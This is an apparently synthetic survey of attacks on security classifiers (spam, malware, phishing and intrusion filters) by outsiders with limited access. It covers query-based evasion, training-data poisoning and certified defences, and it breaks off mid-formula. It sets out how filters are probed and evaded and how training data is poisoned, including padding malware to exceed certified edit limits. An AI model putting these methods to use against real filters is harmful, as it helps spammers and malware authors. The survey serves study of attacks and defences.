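# Attacks on security classifiers by adversaries with minimal access, and the designs that limit the damage

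## What a security classifier does and what an outside attacker can see and change

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless when the senders of the harmful ones want it to fail. Spam filters are the most familiar example, and others include malware, phishing and intrusion detectors. Engineers train the model on labeled examples, then run it on new messages, files or network traffic as these arrive. Unlike a model that forecasts electricity demand, a security classifier faces people who change its inputs to defeat it. Spammers, for example, rewrite their messages in response to the filter.

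Research on this contest began with spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated filtering as a game between a classifier that is penalized for its mistakes and an adversary who is penalized for each change to a message and rewarded when the message gets through. They noted that spammers had learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation, and that they moved on to new tricks once the filters caught up. The adversary in their game knew everything about the filter, including its learned probabilities, which they conceded was unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and replaced it. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, may submit others, and sees only the verdict on each. The attacker only needs to find a message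 that passes and still does its job without much alteration, not reconstruct the filter.

Attackers of this second kind have minimal access. They can submit inputs, and perhaps see a verdict or slip some examples into the training data, but they cannot read or change the model itself. People who send spam or malware are normally in this position, because security firms mostly keep their models private. Their access still varies widely. Someone who mails strangers and never hears back can learn far less about the filter than someone who owns a mailbox behind it.

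### From input to verdict

Preprocessing code turns the raw message into features, which are measured attributes such as its words, its links, or the age of the sending address. The model combines the features into one number, the score. If the score is above a threshold the operator set beforehand, the verdict is "harmful".

In a linear classifier, a type that Lowd and Meek found common among spam filters, every feature has a weight and the score is the weighted sum. The filter flags a message $x$ when $w \cdot x > T$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $T$ the threshold. Naive Bayes, the linear type that Dalvi and colleagues studied, gets its weights by counting. For each feature value the training program compares how often that value turns up in harmful and in harmless messages and takes the logarithm of the ratio. The score is then

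$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{harmful})}{P(x_i\mid \text{harmless})}.$$

The sum treats the features as independent within each class, which is why the classifier is called "naive". The more harm the operator expects from losing a legitimate message, relative to letting a spam message through, the higher the threshold should be.

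In an invented example, a filter has a threshold of 5. A message scores 2.5 points for talk of prizes, 3.5 for a shortened link and 2.5 for an unfamiliar sender, and loses half a point because it contains the recipient's real name. The filter blocks the message because its total is 8, which is 3 points over the threshold. An attacker has to close this margin, which Dalvi and colleagues call the gap.

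In a working product, the model is one of several components. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper whose authors include security practitioners, stresses that other code prepares the model's input and that further steps decide what to do with its output. Some inputs never reach the model. In network intrusion detection, for example, traffic that matches a known attack signature may be handled separately, without machine learning. A fixed rule may therefore stop an attacker who can evade the model, and any attacker it stops may draw wrong conclusions about the model.

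### Error rates, and why a few false alarms matter

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Engineers plot one rate against the other in a receiver operating characteristic curve to choose a threshold.

The person who handles the alarms needs to know what fraction of them are correct, which depends on how rare harmful inputs are as well as on both rates. Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 messages, or 1%, are harmful. With a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the filter catches 9,500 harmful messages and wrongly flags 990 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so about 91% of its alarms are correct. The table compares this case with two kinds of damage.

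| Situation | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| False-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 2% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| True-positive rate falls from 95% to 50% | 5,000 | 990 | 83% |

In the second row, a false-positive rate of only 2% makes two alarms in three false, although the filter still catches every harmful message it caught before. Analysts or users will start to ignore such a filter. Even at a false-positive rate of just under 1%, half the alarms are false. The third row is much worse for the people who receive the extra 4,500 harmful messages, but the alarms are almost as reliable as before, so an operator who monitors only their reliability could miss the problem.

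An attacker could produce the result in the second row by corrupting the training data until the model classifies ordinary messages as suspicious. The attacker could also send decoys, which are harmless messages that resemble spam closely enough to trigger the filter. Adding 18,810 decoys to the million messages would produce the same 32%, even though they would make up less than 2% of the traffic. The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms but lets more harmful mail through, so the attack can also help other spammers.

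### What the attacker wants

The standard vocabulary for these attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks on predictive models by three aims: to make the model produce the output the attacker wants, to deny other people timely and reliable use of it, and to extract private information from or about it. NIST's corrections since this edition was completed in March 2025 have not changed the definitions.

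Evasion serves the first aim. The attacker changes a harmful input so that the trained classifier passes it, without changing the model. In poisoning, the attacker places examples in the training data so that the classifier learns something false. Poisoning can target particular inputs. For example, a firm might want a mail provider's filter to block a rival's newsletter. The firm cannot edit the newsletter, so it has to change what the filter learns about similar messages. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) study such targeted attacks in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* and point out that the attacker also wants the filter to keep working on everything else, because a filter that suddenly misjudges many messages attracts attention.

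An availability attack instead aims to make the classifier unusable through false alarms, widespread errors or slowness. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the spam filter SpamBayes useless with access to 1% of its training messages. The NIST index lists several forms of poisoning as availability attacks on predictive models, along with inputs that increase computing time and energy use. It has no entry for flooding a trained model with decoys, although this seems to meet the general definition.

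Copying the model, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, falls under the third aim. For a spammer, the copy is mostly a tool for running trials that nobody else can log.

### Knowledge and control: the FAIL model

Suciu and colleagues describe an attacker along four dimensions whose initials spell FAIL: features, algorithm, instances and leverage. The first three concern what the attacker knows, while leverage is the set of features the attacker can modify. They attach questions to each dimension. A spammer who advertises counterfeit watches to customers of a large mail provider illustrates how these questions work.

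Suciu and colleagues ask which features the defender could keep secret and whether the attacker can obtain their exact values. The watch seller can assume that the filter looks at words and links. She probably does not know what reputation score the provider has given her sending address, or even whether there is one. An attacker may still be able to influence a secret feature. The watch seller can improve her reputation by behaving well for a while, without learning the score.

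The attacker can only guess which algorithm the filter uses. She may suppose that it is linear because many filters are, but she cannot read its weights. Her instances, or labelled training examples, come from public spam collections and her own mailbox, while the provider trains on mail that she will never see.

Her trade limits her leverage. She can reword the text freely, but she cannot change how recipients treated her earlier messages, and she cannot remove the link to her shop without losing the sales. Suciu and colleagues observe that features outside the attacker's control can cancel the effect of those she changes. Features can also depend on one another, so changing one can alter others that she meant to leave alone.

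With this partial picture, the attacker can train a surrogate model, a private stand-in for the real filter, and look for messages that get past it. If such a message also gets past the real filter, the attack transfers. But the surrogate can mislead her. If it lacks a feature that the provider uses, its score leaves out part of the evidence against her. If she trained it on too few messages, it may miss messages that the provider's filter would catch, and she will overestimate her chances. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that attributes good transfer to the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

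If attacks built on a poor surrogate still transfer to the real model, a defender gains little by hiding that model. Earlier experiments often varied only the algorithm and gave the attacker the full list of features, whereas security firms tend to hide features. When Suciu and colleagues weakened the attacker in more ways, an evasion attack from earlier work became less effective, so hiding features has some value, at least against the attack they tried.

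The same four headings can be used to classify defences. Suciu and colleagues examine whether each defence hides something under one of these headings or makes the attack itself harder, and they warn about defences that rest on an unstated assumption. For instance, one method for cleaning training data drops any example that lowers the model's accuracy. It relies on the attacker not knowing the training set, and its inventors had not tested it against an attacker who knew everything else well.

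### Kinds of access, from weakest to strongest

FAIL describes what an attacker knows and can alter. It only partly specifies the feedback an attacker gets after an attempt, which can matter as much to an outsider.

| Access | What the attacker gets | Example with email |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | Nothing comes back | Mailing strangers and never learning what happened |
| Delayed or indirect feedback | A sign that arrives late and has several possible causes | Sales drop, or an account stops working days later |
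| Label only | The verdict on each input | Owning a mailbox at the provider and checking which folder a message lands in |
| Scores | A number for each input | A filter that writes its spam score into the message header |
| Contribution to training data | Influence on the next version of the model | Messages and "not spam" reports that the provider later trains on |
| Public copy of the model | The model itself, with unlimited private trials | A filter that anyone can download |

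Seeing scores instead of labels helps an attacker more than it may appear. If the sender of the invented prize message above tones down the wording, the score falls from 8 to 5.5. A sender who sees the scores learns that the change removed 2.5 points and that another half point must go. With only labels, the sender learns that the filter still blocks the message, and can't tell whether a change helped until the verdict flips. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that use scores "score-based" and attacks that use only labels "decision-based".

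The first four rows are clearly ordered, because each kind of access includes what the row above it offers. Contributing to training data is harder to rank, because it lets an attacker change the model but provides no feedback by itself. A sender might poison a filter for weeks without seeing a verdict, and scores would help her more if she wanted to get one particular message through tomorrow. Training data contribution is near the bottom of the table because a poisoned model can harm all its users.

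Attackers who can contribute training data usually cannot choose its labels. In malware detection, they can submit files to the platforms that collect training samples, but antivirus engines or the defender's staff assign the labels. Researchers call an attack under this restriction clean-label poisoning. An attacker with a public copy of the classifier has more than minimal access, because they can read the model.

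Much of the literature uses the term "black box" for most of the cases in this table. Vassilev and colleagues apply it to attackers with minimal or no knowledge of the system, whether or not they can query it, and count both score-based and decision-based attacks as black-box evasion. Suciu and colleagues compared two earlier papers and found that the black-box attacker in one knew the complete feature representation, while the attacker in the other had only the raw data. The term means that the attacker does not know the inside of the model, but it does not specify whether the attacker sees a score, a label or nothing. An experiment that returned scores for thousands of inputs is therefore weak evidence about a spammer who gets no reply. Apruzzese and colleagues propose that future work stop using colour terms such as "black box".

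### Open, closed and invisible systems

Apruzzese and colleagues instead classify systems by how they relate to their users. An open system has public source code. A closed system is proprietary, and its makers distribute it to users who cannot inspect its code or internal components. It may be free to use, or restricted by a fee or a query cap. Users can typically choose the input and see the output of both open and closed systems.

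When a security system is invisible, an attacker often cannot tell what it has decided. Administrators or developers control the system, while ordinary users, and attackers posing as them, experience only its effects. An intrusion detector may raise an alarm that an administrator reads an hour later and responds to by blocking a machine, or it may only log the event. The person affected may not know whether anything happened, when, why, or what changed. Facebook has several layers of defence, and a blocked spammer typically cannot tell which one was responsible.

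These categories describe a particular attacker's access to a system, so one product can fall under two of them at once. A commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues examined was closed and invisible to the people who build phishing pages. To see its verdict, an attacker would have had to subscribe to the company's security product, open the phishing page through it, and wait for the address to appear on a blocklist. This would have given the attacker a slow form of label-only access. In *FRAME*, a method for assessing risks to machine-learning systems (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), the system's owner fills in the questionnaire for one specific threat actor, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, because each has different capabilities, knowledge and aims.

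### What an attack costs

Suciu and colleagues count the attacker's budget among the constraints on any attack, for instance the largest number of poisoned examples she can afford to plant or of queries she can send. A query that the filter flags may carry a further price, the loss of an account or an address. There is also the damage that an attack does to the attacker's own message. Lowd and Meek write this as

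$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|,$$

where $x^a$ is the message that the sender would most like to send, $x$ is the one she sends instead, and $a_i$ is the price of changing feature $i$. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. Dalvi and colleagues add the stopping rule: the adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap, and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth.

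In the invented filter, the message scored 3 points above the threshold. Suppose that plainer wording removes 2.5 points and costs the sender 1, adding a paragraph of ordinary text removes 1 point and costs 1, and dropping the link removes 3.5 points but costs 10, because the link earns the money. The sender makes the first two changes, which together cost 2 and lower the score to 4.5, so the message gets through.

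Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the purpose of a security measure is to raise an attacker's costs, since an attacker with enough resources will succeed against anything, and that the measure has costs of its own. Suppose the operator of the invented filter counts an unfamiliar sender as 6 points instead of 2.5. The message now scores 11.5, so the low-cost changes are no longer enough and the sender must also remove her link, for a total cost of 12. But 6 points is already above the threshold, so the filter would treat every honest stranger who writes to one of the provider's customers as a suspected spammer unless something else in the message lowered the score.

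## Mathematical results on how little access is enough and what a defence can guarantee

In the invented example, the sender knew how many points each change would take off her score. An outsider has to learn this by sending messages, and theorists can work out how many she needs. They can also calculate how much false training data would defeat every possible learning method, and for a few designs they can prove that no attack below a certain size will change a verdict. These theorems are exact, but they concern idealised filters and attackers, so they apply to real systems only as far as their assumptions hold.

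### Learning a linear filter from its verdicts

Suppose first that every feature is a number the attacker can set freely. In Lowd and Meek's method, she starts with one blocked message and one passing message, then changes the first into the second one feature at a time, submitting each version. When the verdict flips, the feature she has just changed must carry some weight in the filter. She then tries a value halfway between that feature's old and new values, keeps the half of the interval that contains the flip, and repeats. After ten of these queries, she has located the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the interval's original length.

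From there she can measure the weights of the other features relative to the first. She moves the first feature by one unit, which puts the message a known distance inside the passing region, and then uses the same halving method to find how far a second feature must move for the message to be blocked again. If the second feature has to move four units to undo one unit of the first, it has a quarter of the weight. The attacker learns only the ratios between weights, but that is enough, because multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't change any verdict.

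With 100 features and ten halvings for each, the procedure takes about 1,000 queries, plus at most 100 to find the first feature. Doubling the precision takes 100 more. An attacker who could see the scores of a linear filter would need 101 queries, one for the starting message and one for each feature changed on its own.

Once she knows the ratios, she can easily find the lowest-cost evasion. If her costs add up feature by feature, she should change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, since changing any other would cost more for the same reduction in score. For email, this can produce absurd results, such as a message with several hundred copies of one innocent word.

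The filters that Lowd and Meek tested recorded only whether a word was present, so an attacker could not change a feature by a fraction. To measure one word's weight, the attacker would need a message so close to the boundary that adding or removing that word alone changes its classification. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether such a message exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They showed that a fast method would also solve the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers on a list add up to a given total.

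The attacker does not need to know the classifier's weights. She starts from a message that passes and lists its differences from the message she wants to send. She undoes them one at a time, keeping each reversal only if the message still passes. Then she tries to replace two of the remaining differences with a single new one. When neither step can remove any more, her message has at most twice as many differences as the best possible one, provided that every difference is equally bad for her.

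Lowd and Meek ran an optimised version of this search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. They had trained two linear filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand.

| Words the attacker could change | Median queries, naive Bayes | Median queries, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
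| The 1,000 most common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

The median message needed between 10 and 34 changed words, and more than half of the runs came within 17% of the fewest possible changes. The worst run took about 6.5 million queries. The table leaves out the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy that could not start because no change to the message body flipped the verdict. Lowd and Meek designed the search to be easy to analyse and expected that an attacker who knew something about email would need far fewer queries. Even so, thousands of test messages are a lot for an attacker who risks losing an account with each one.

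An attacker can learn some fixed rules with far fewer queries. If a rule blocks messages that have features A and B but lack C, the attacker takes one blocked message and reverses each feature in turn. Each reversal that lets the message through reveals one condition of the rule. With 50 possible features, this takes 50 queries. At the other extreme, Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that passes exactly two inputs. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying every input. This classifier resists probing because it blocks almost all input. An operator could accept that for a short list of approved programs, but not for email.

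### Evading without learning the boundary

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012), which extends Lowd and Meek's work, proves that an attacker who wants to get one message through can find a nearly optimal evasion without learning most of the filter's boundary. The proof requires that either the blocked region or the passing region be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear filters satisfy this condition, as does an anomaly detector that accepts everything within a fixed distance of normal traffic.

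When the blocked region is convex and the attacker's costs add up feature by feature, she can pick a budget and try every message that spends all of it on raising or lowering a single feature. With 100 features, there are 200 such messages. If the filter blocks them all, the budget is too small, because convexity means the filter also blocks every message between those 200 points, including all those that divide the same budget among several features. If one of the 200 passes, she has an evasion within that budget and can try a smaller one.

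Suppose the attacker knows at the outset that the minimum cost of evasion is between 1 and 16. Five rounds of queries, at most 1,000 in total, bring her within 10% of that minimum. Against a linear filter, she can rule out up to half of the directions in advance, which lowers the maximum to about 500 queries. Nelson and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no method can succeed with fewer queries than there are features. A defender can therefore force the attacker to make more queries by adding features she has to consider, but the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of features.

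The search is much harder if the passing region is convex, as in the anomaly detector. That region may come within the attacker's budget somewhere between her 200 test points, so she could miss it. The known method explores the passing region by random walks and needs a number of queries that grows with the fifth power of the number of features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 100 features, this is on the order of ten billion queries. No one could send that many to a mail provider, although theorists call the method efficient because the growth is polynomial. The result does not rule out a faster method, so it is weak grounds for preferring anomaly detectors.

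The attacker's idea of cost matters too. If she measures an alteration by its straight-line distance from the message she wants, and the blocked region is convex, then the number of queries in the worst case is at least

$$\left(\frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{(1+\epsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2},$$

where $D$ is the number of features and $\epsilon$ is the excess over the minimum cost that she will accept. With 100 features, getting within 10% of the minimum takes at least $10^{37}$ queries, and getting within a factor of two takes about 1.3 million. This is little comfort to a defender, who cannot decide how the attacker measures her costs. An attacker who is content to pay ten times the minimum can also go back to the search with 200 messages per round.

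All these counts assume that the attacker knows the features, can submit any combination of values, and always gets a correct verdict from a filter that stays the same. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may see only some of the verdicts and know only some of the features. They must also submit real emails instead of lists of numbers, and constructing an object with a prescribed set of features is generally difficult. If the object is a program, it must also still run. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter is still useful after the operator retrains it.

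Flagged queries also count the same as any others. Whenever the budget is too low, the filter flags all 200 messages in the round, which are all variations on the message the attacker wants to send. Nelson and colleagues remark that this makes her intentions easier to infer, but they set this problem aside because they wanted to analyse the best possible attack.

A defender might disrupt an attacker's search by choosing at random between several classifiers. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) summarises an analysis of when this helps. Against targeted attacks, the best policy tends to be to choose among the classifiers with equal probability, regardless of their accuracy, while against indiscriminate attacks it tends to be not to randomise at all. With equal probabilities, the operator uses the worst classifier as often as the best one, so ordinary users experience more errors.

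### How much false training data any learner can survive

An attacker who contributes training data can do harm without seeing any of the classifier's verdicts. Kearns and Li studied the worst case in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, using a model that Leslie Valiant had introduced. Each time the learner asks for an example, it receives an honest one with probability $1-\eta$ and, with probability $\eta$, one that an adversary has chosen, including its label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of honest examples and the current state of the learning program.

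Under these conditions, no learner can guarantee an error rate of $e$ if the malicious share reaches

$$\eta = \frac{e}{1+e}.$$

For an error rate of 5%, the limit is 4.8%. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states that the limit holds for any nontrivial class of rules and any number of examples.

An example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that 5% of honest mail consists of one newsletter, and that 476 of 10,000 training messages come from the attacker. The other 9,524 include about 476 copies of the newsletter labelled "harmless", and the attacker adds 476 copies labelled "harmful". The learner would receive the same data if the newsletter were harmful and the attacker had supplied the "harmless" copies. Whichever label it chooses will therefore be wrong in one of the two situations, for 5% of the mail. Collecting more data does not help, because the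 number of attacker messages grows in proportion. Randomised rules can do somewhat better than the formula, since a filter that labelled each copy of the newsletter at random would be wrong only half the time, but few recipients would want such a filter.

The 4.8% is a ceiling for the best conceivable learner, and actual programs can fail far below it, as SpamBayes did at 1%. Getting close to the ceiling is also expensive. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that if the malicious share is $\Delta$ below the limit, the learner needs on the order of

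$$\frac{e}{\Delta^2} + \frac{d}{\Delta}$$

examples, where $d$ measures how flexible the class of rules is. For linear filters with 100 features, $d$ is 101. Leaving aside a constant factor, a learner that has to guarantee 5% error needs about 10,600 examples if the malicious share is one percentage point below the limit, and about 151,000 if it is a tenth of a point below.

Kearns and Li also found limits on computing time. For simple rules that require several conditions at once, a fast learner that got close to the ceiling would provide a better approximate solution to set cover, a well-known hard optimisation problem. They also showed that learners using only harmful or only harmless examples tolerate less corruption than learners using both, which is a reason for caution about detectors trained on normal traffic alone.

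In this model, chance decides which examples the adversary controls. In a related model called nasty noise, a stronger adversary reads the whole training set first and then chooses which examples to replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. The lowest error that a deterministic rule can guarantee is $\eta/(1-\eta)$ against the first adversary, which is Kearns and Li's formula rearranged, and $2\eta$ against the second. With 4.8% of the data corrupted, these errors are 5% and 9.5%. The stronger adversary does more damage because she can remove honest copies of the newsletter as well as add false ones. Someone who submits samples from outside is closer to the first adversary, while someone with write access to the stored training data is closer to the second.

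These error limits do not account for computing time. Blanc and colleagues raise the new question of whether a learner that has to finish in reasonable time loses even more to the stronger adversary. If the learner must work for every possible distribution of inputs, it loses nothing beyond the difference already described. They show how to convert any fast learner that achieves error $\epsilon$ against the first adversary into one that achieves about $\epsilon(1-\eta)+\eta$ against the second.

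The answer changes when the learner only has to handle one known distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct problems in which the share of corrupted data a learner can tolerate is smaller against the stronger adversary, by any factor they choose. They built these problems from pseudorandom functions and error-correcting codes, so the result is not evidence that a spam filter has this weakness.

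The analysis by Blanc and colleagues bears on how engineers treat contradictory data. If the correct rule is fixed and the training set labels the same input once as harmful and once as harmless, at least one label must be false. A learner can use this contradiction as a clue to what the adversary has been doing, but a learner that lets such pairs cancel out discards the clue. They prove that for learners that cancel such pairs, the two adversaries differ by at most about a factor of two in the share of data they need, partly because these learners never had the advantage that the clue would give them against the weaker adversary.

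### Tampering with correctly labelled examples

Kearns and Li's adversary depends on false labels, which outsiders often cannot assign. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, therefore let the adversary replace each training example with probability $p$, but only with a correctly labelled example.

This restriction protects the learner's overall accuracy. If some rule fits all the honest data, learning remains possible under such tampering essentially whenever it was possible without it. The guarantee disappears if the adversary sees each honest example before deciding whether to replace it, even if she can replace only a share $p$ of the total. Suppose 4% of mail belongs to a rare type and she can replace 5% of the examples. She can replace every rare message with a correctly labelled message of a common type, and the filter will never learn about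 the rare type. If the 5% had been chosen at random, about 95% of the rare messages would have remained.

Targeted attacks work even when chance chooses the examples, although the guaranteed effect is small. Let $\mu$ be the probability that the finished classifier misjudges one particular input, given the luck of which examples end up in its training data. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe an attack that raises this probability by

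$$\frac{p\,\mu(1-\mu)}{1-p+p\mu}.$$

If the classifier would misjudge the input in 10% of training runs without an attack, an adversary who controls 5% of the training examples raises that to about 10.5%, and one who controls half raises it to about 18%. The attack works on any learner, but an attack designed for a particular filter could do better.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, obtained a much stronger result for an adversary who chooses which examples to replace. By replacing only about $\sqrt{m}$ of the $m$ training examples, again with correctly labelled ones, she can raise the probability of a given failure from any fixed starting value to nearly 1. For a training set of one million, $\sqrt{m}$ is 1,000, or 0.1%, though the theorem allows for a constant multiple of this number. The attack runs in polynomial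 time and does not require seeing future examples.

Coin tosses show why the square root appears. In 10,000 fair tosses, the number of heads typically varies by about 50 around 5,000, and it exceeds 5,064 about 10% of the time. Someone who could turn over any 180 coins she chose would raise that chance to 99%. If a failure occurs by chance in one training run out of ten, most training sets are within a few hundred well-chosen changes of one that produces it.

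The theorem applies only if the learner is deterministic and the failure already has a constant probability without any attack. It therefore does not cover an input that the classifier judges correctly in practically every training run. The adversary must also be able to run the learner herself, draw fresh examples from the same distribution as the honest data, find out their correct labels, and replace examples that other people supplied. An outsider who only uploads files lacks most of these powers. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody call the attack "black-box" only because the adversary does not inspect the learning program's code.

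Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved a similar result for evasion. If an input has $n$ independent features and the classifier has a constant error rate, an attacker can find a misclassified input by changing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of them, or about 100 for 10,000 features. But the words in an email and the bytes of a program are not independent. An attack also succeeds in the theorem whenever the classifier is wrong about the altered input. The changes might turn an advertisement for counterfeit watches into a harmless message that the filter blocks by mistake, which would not help the seller.

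### Partition voting

A defender can use the same kind of counting by limiting how much harm one training example can do. Levine and Feizi did this in 2020 with a method they called Deep Partition Aggregation. A hash function, which turns any piece of data into a fixed but random-looking number, assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups. The operator trains a separate model on each group, and the $k$ models vote on every new input. Each example belongs to only one group, so an attacker who inserts or deletes one example can change at most one model's vote.

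Suppose that 170 of 250 models call a file harmful and 80 call it harmless. Each changed vote moves one model from the larger side to the smaller, so 44 changes leave a majority of 126 to 124, and 45 could produce a tie. The verdict on this file therefore survives any 44 insertions and deletions in the training data, even if the attacker knows the hash function, the models and all the other training data, and assigns whatever labels she likes. Replacing one example with another counts as a deletion plus an insertion and may affect two groups, so the certificate covers 22 replacements.

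The main drawback is that each model is trained on little data. If the training set has one million examples, each of the 250 models learns from 4,000. With 1,000 models and the same proportion of votes, 680 to 320, the verdict would hold against 179 changes. But each model would have only 1,000 examples and would probably make more mistakes, which would narrow the margin.

The certified limit of 44 examples is also only 0.0044% of a training set of a million. That might be enough where contributing examples is difficult, for instance if an analyst examines every sample before it enters the training data, but a bulk mailer can send 44 messages in a moment. The proof no longer applies beyond the limit, though an attack could still fail because the attacker would have to find examples that each change a vote.

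The argument requires that each model depend only on its own group. Operators can easily violate this condition by choosing the list of features from the complete training set, or by building all 250 models on one component that was trained on outside data. A poisoned example could then influence many votes through the shared part. A labelling service that makes the same mistake about thousands of files can also influence many votes. The certificate guarantees only that the verdict will stay the same, so if 170 models wrongly call a file harmless, that error is protected too. An attacker who alters the file itself instead of the training data can change any number of votes.

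### Randomised smoothing

Proofs against evasion need a different method. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, the operator makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to the features of each copy, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and takes the majority verdict. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the most common verdict has probability $p_A$ and the next most common has probability $p_B$, no change to the features can alter the majority verdict as long as its straight-line length is less than

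$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the standard normal distribution lies. With only two verdicts, $p_B$ is $1-p_A$ and the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies harmful, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs largely overlap, so no classifier can label the two groups very differently. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction the attacker moves. A move of length 0.3 would then lower the share of copies labelled harmful from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 would lower it to 50%.

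Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a large model, so the operator has to estimate them from samples. If the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies harmful, the operator can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, all labelled harmful, the radius rises only to 3.81σ. Every certified verdict requires thousands of runs of the classifier, which is a lot of computation for a system that checks millions of messages. More noise would also enlarge the radius, but it makes the copies harder to classify.

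For most security classifiers, the bigger problem is that the method measures change as straight-line distance. Changing one yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1 is a move of length 1, which is already outside the radius of 0.64 in the example. Straight-line distance makes sense when an attacker is limited to small changes in many numbers, such as the brightness of the pixels in a photograph, but the watch seller can replace whole paragraphs. It suits byte values even less, since 65 and 66 are neighbouring numbers but may stand for unrelated instructions in a program.

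### Deleting bytes at random

In 2023 Huang, Marchant and colleagues published RS-Del, a version of smoothing for sequences such as the bytes of a file. It makes each copy by deleting each byte independently with a fixed probability $q$. The classifier labels each copy, and the majority label is the output, as before. The certificate is measured in edits, meaning bytes that the attacker inserts, deletes or overwrites.

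The argument is short for overwritten bytes. Suppose the attacker overwrites $s$ of them. With probability $q^s$ the random deletion removes all $s$, and what remains of the altered file is then identical to what would have remained of the original. The edits can make a difference only in the other cases, so they can lower the share of harmful verdicts by at most $1-q^s$. If the share was $p$ before the attack, the majority verdict stands as long as

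$$p - 1 + q^s > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $q$ at 99% and $p$ at 95%, the condition holds for up to 59 edits. This limit covers any mix of insertions, deletions and overwritten bytes, because overwriting a byte is the most damaging edit for this proof. If the operator deletes only 90% of the bytes, the certificate shrinks to 5 edits. Certifying many edits therefore requires a classifier that can recognise malware from about 1% of its bytes. Even if the classifier recognised every copy, a 99% deletion rate would certify at most 68 edits.

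The operator can also lower the share of harmful verdicts needed to block a file. With a threshold of 30% instead of 50%, the system would still block the file in the example after up to 104 edits, but it would also block more harmless files.

Edits are a more natural measure than straight-line distance because they correspond to changes an attacker can make to a file. The certificate covers every set of edits within its limit, including many that no malware author would try because they would break the program. But an attacker can far exceed a limit of 59 or 104 edits by appending a few thousand bytes that the program never executes. A monotone classifier's guarantee covers any number of additions, since its score for harm cannot fall when an attacker adds features, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who removes the features that led to detection.

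## Laboratory experiments on probing a classifier with queries, and on detecting the probing

Lowd and Meek counted the queries needed to attack linear filters, and Nelson and colleagues did the same for filters with convex regions. Many current classifiers are neural networks, whose curved boundaries nobody can write down, so researchers measure how many queries an attack needs by running it. Most of these experiments use photographs, where an attacker can change every pixel a little without spoiling the picture. Emails and programs can't be changed that way, so the query counts are only a rough guide for spam and malware. The experiments are more useful for comparing kinds of feedback, search and defence.

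### Searching with scores

Suppose a classifier gives an input a harm score of 8, and the attacker can adjust two numeric features. She raises the first by 0.1 and the score falls to 7.8. She puts it back, raises the second by 0.1, and the score rises to 8.05. Near this input, the score falls by 2 for each unit increase in the first feature and rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in the second. If she raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 0.25, she can expect a score of about 5.9. This forecast would be exact for a linear classifier. In a neural network, these rates differ between inputs, so she measures them again at the new input and takes another step.

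Measuring one feature at a time is slow for photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a single round of measurements would take one query for each. Later attacks change all the numbers at once in a random pattern, record the effect on the score, and repeat this with other patterns. If $f(x)$ is the score, $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are the patterns and $\sigma$ is a small step, the estimated slope is

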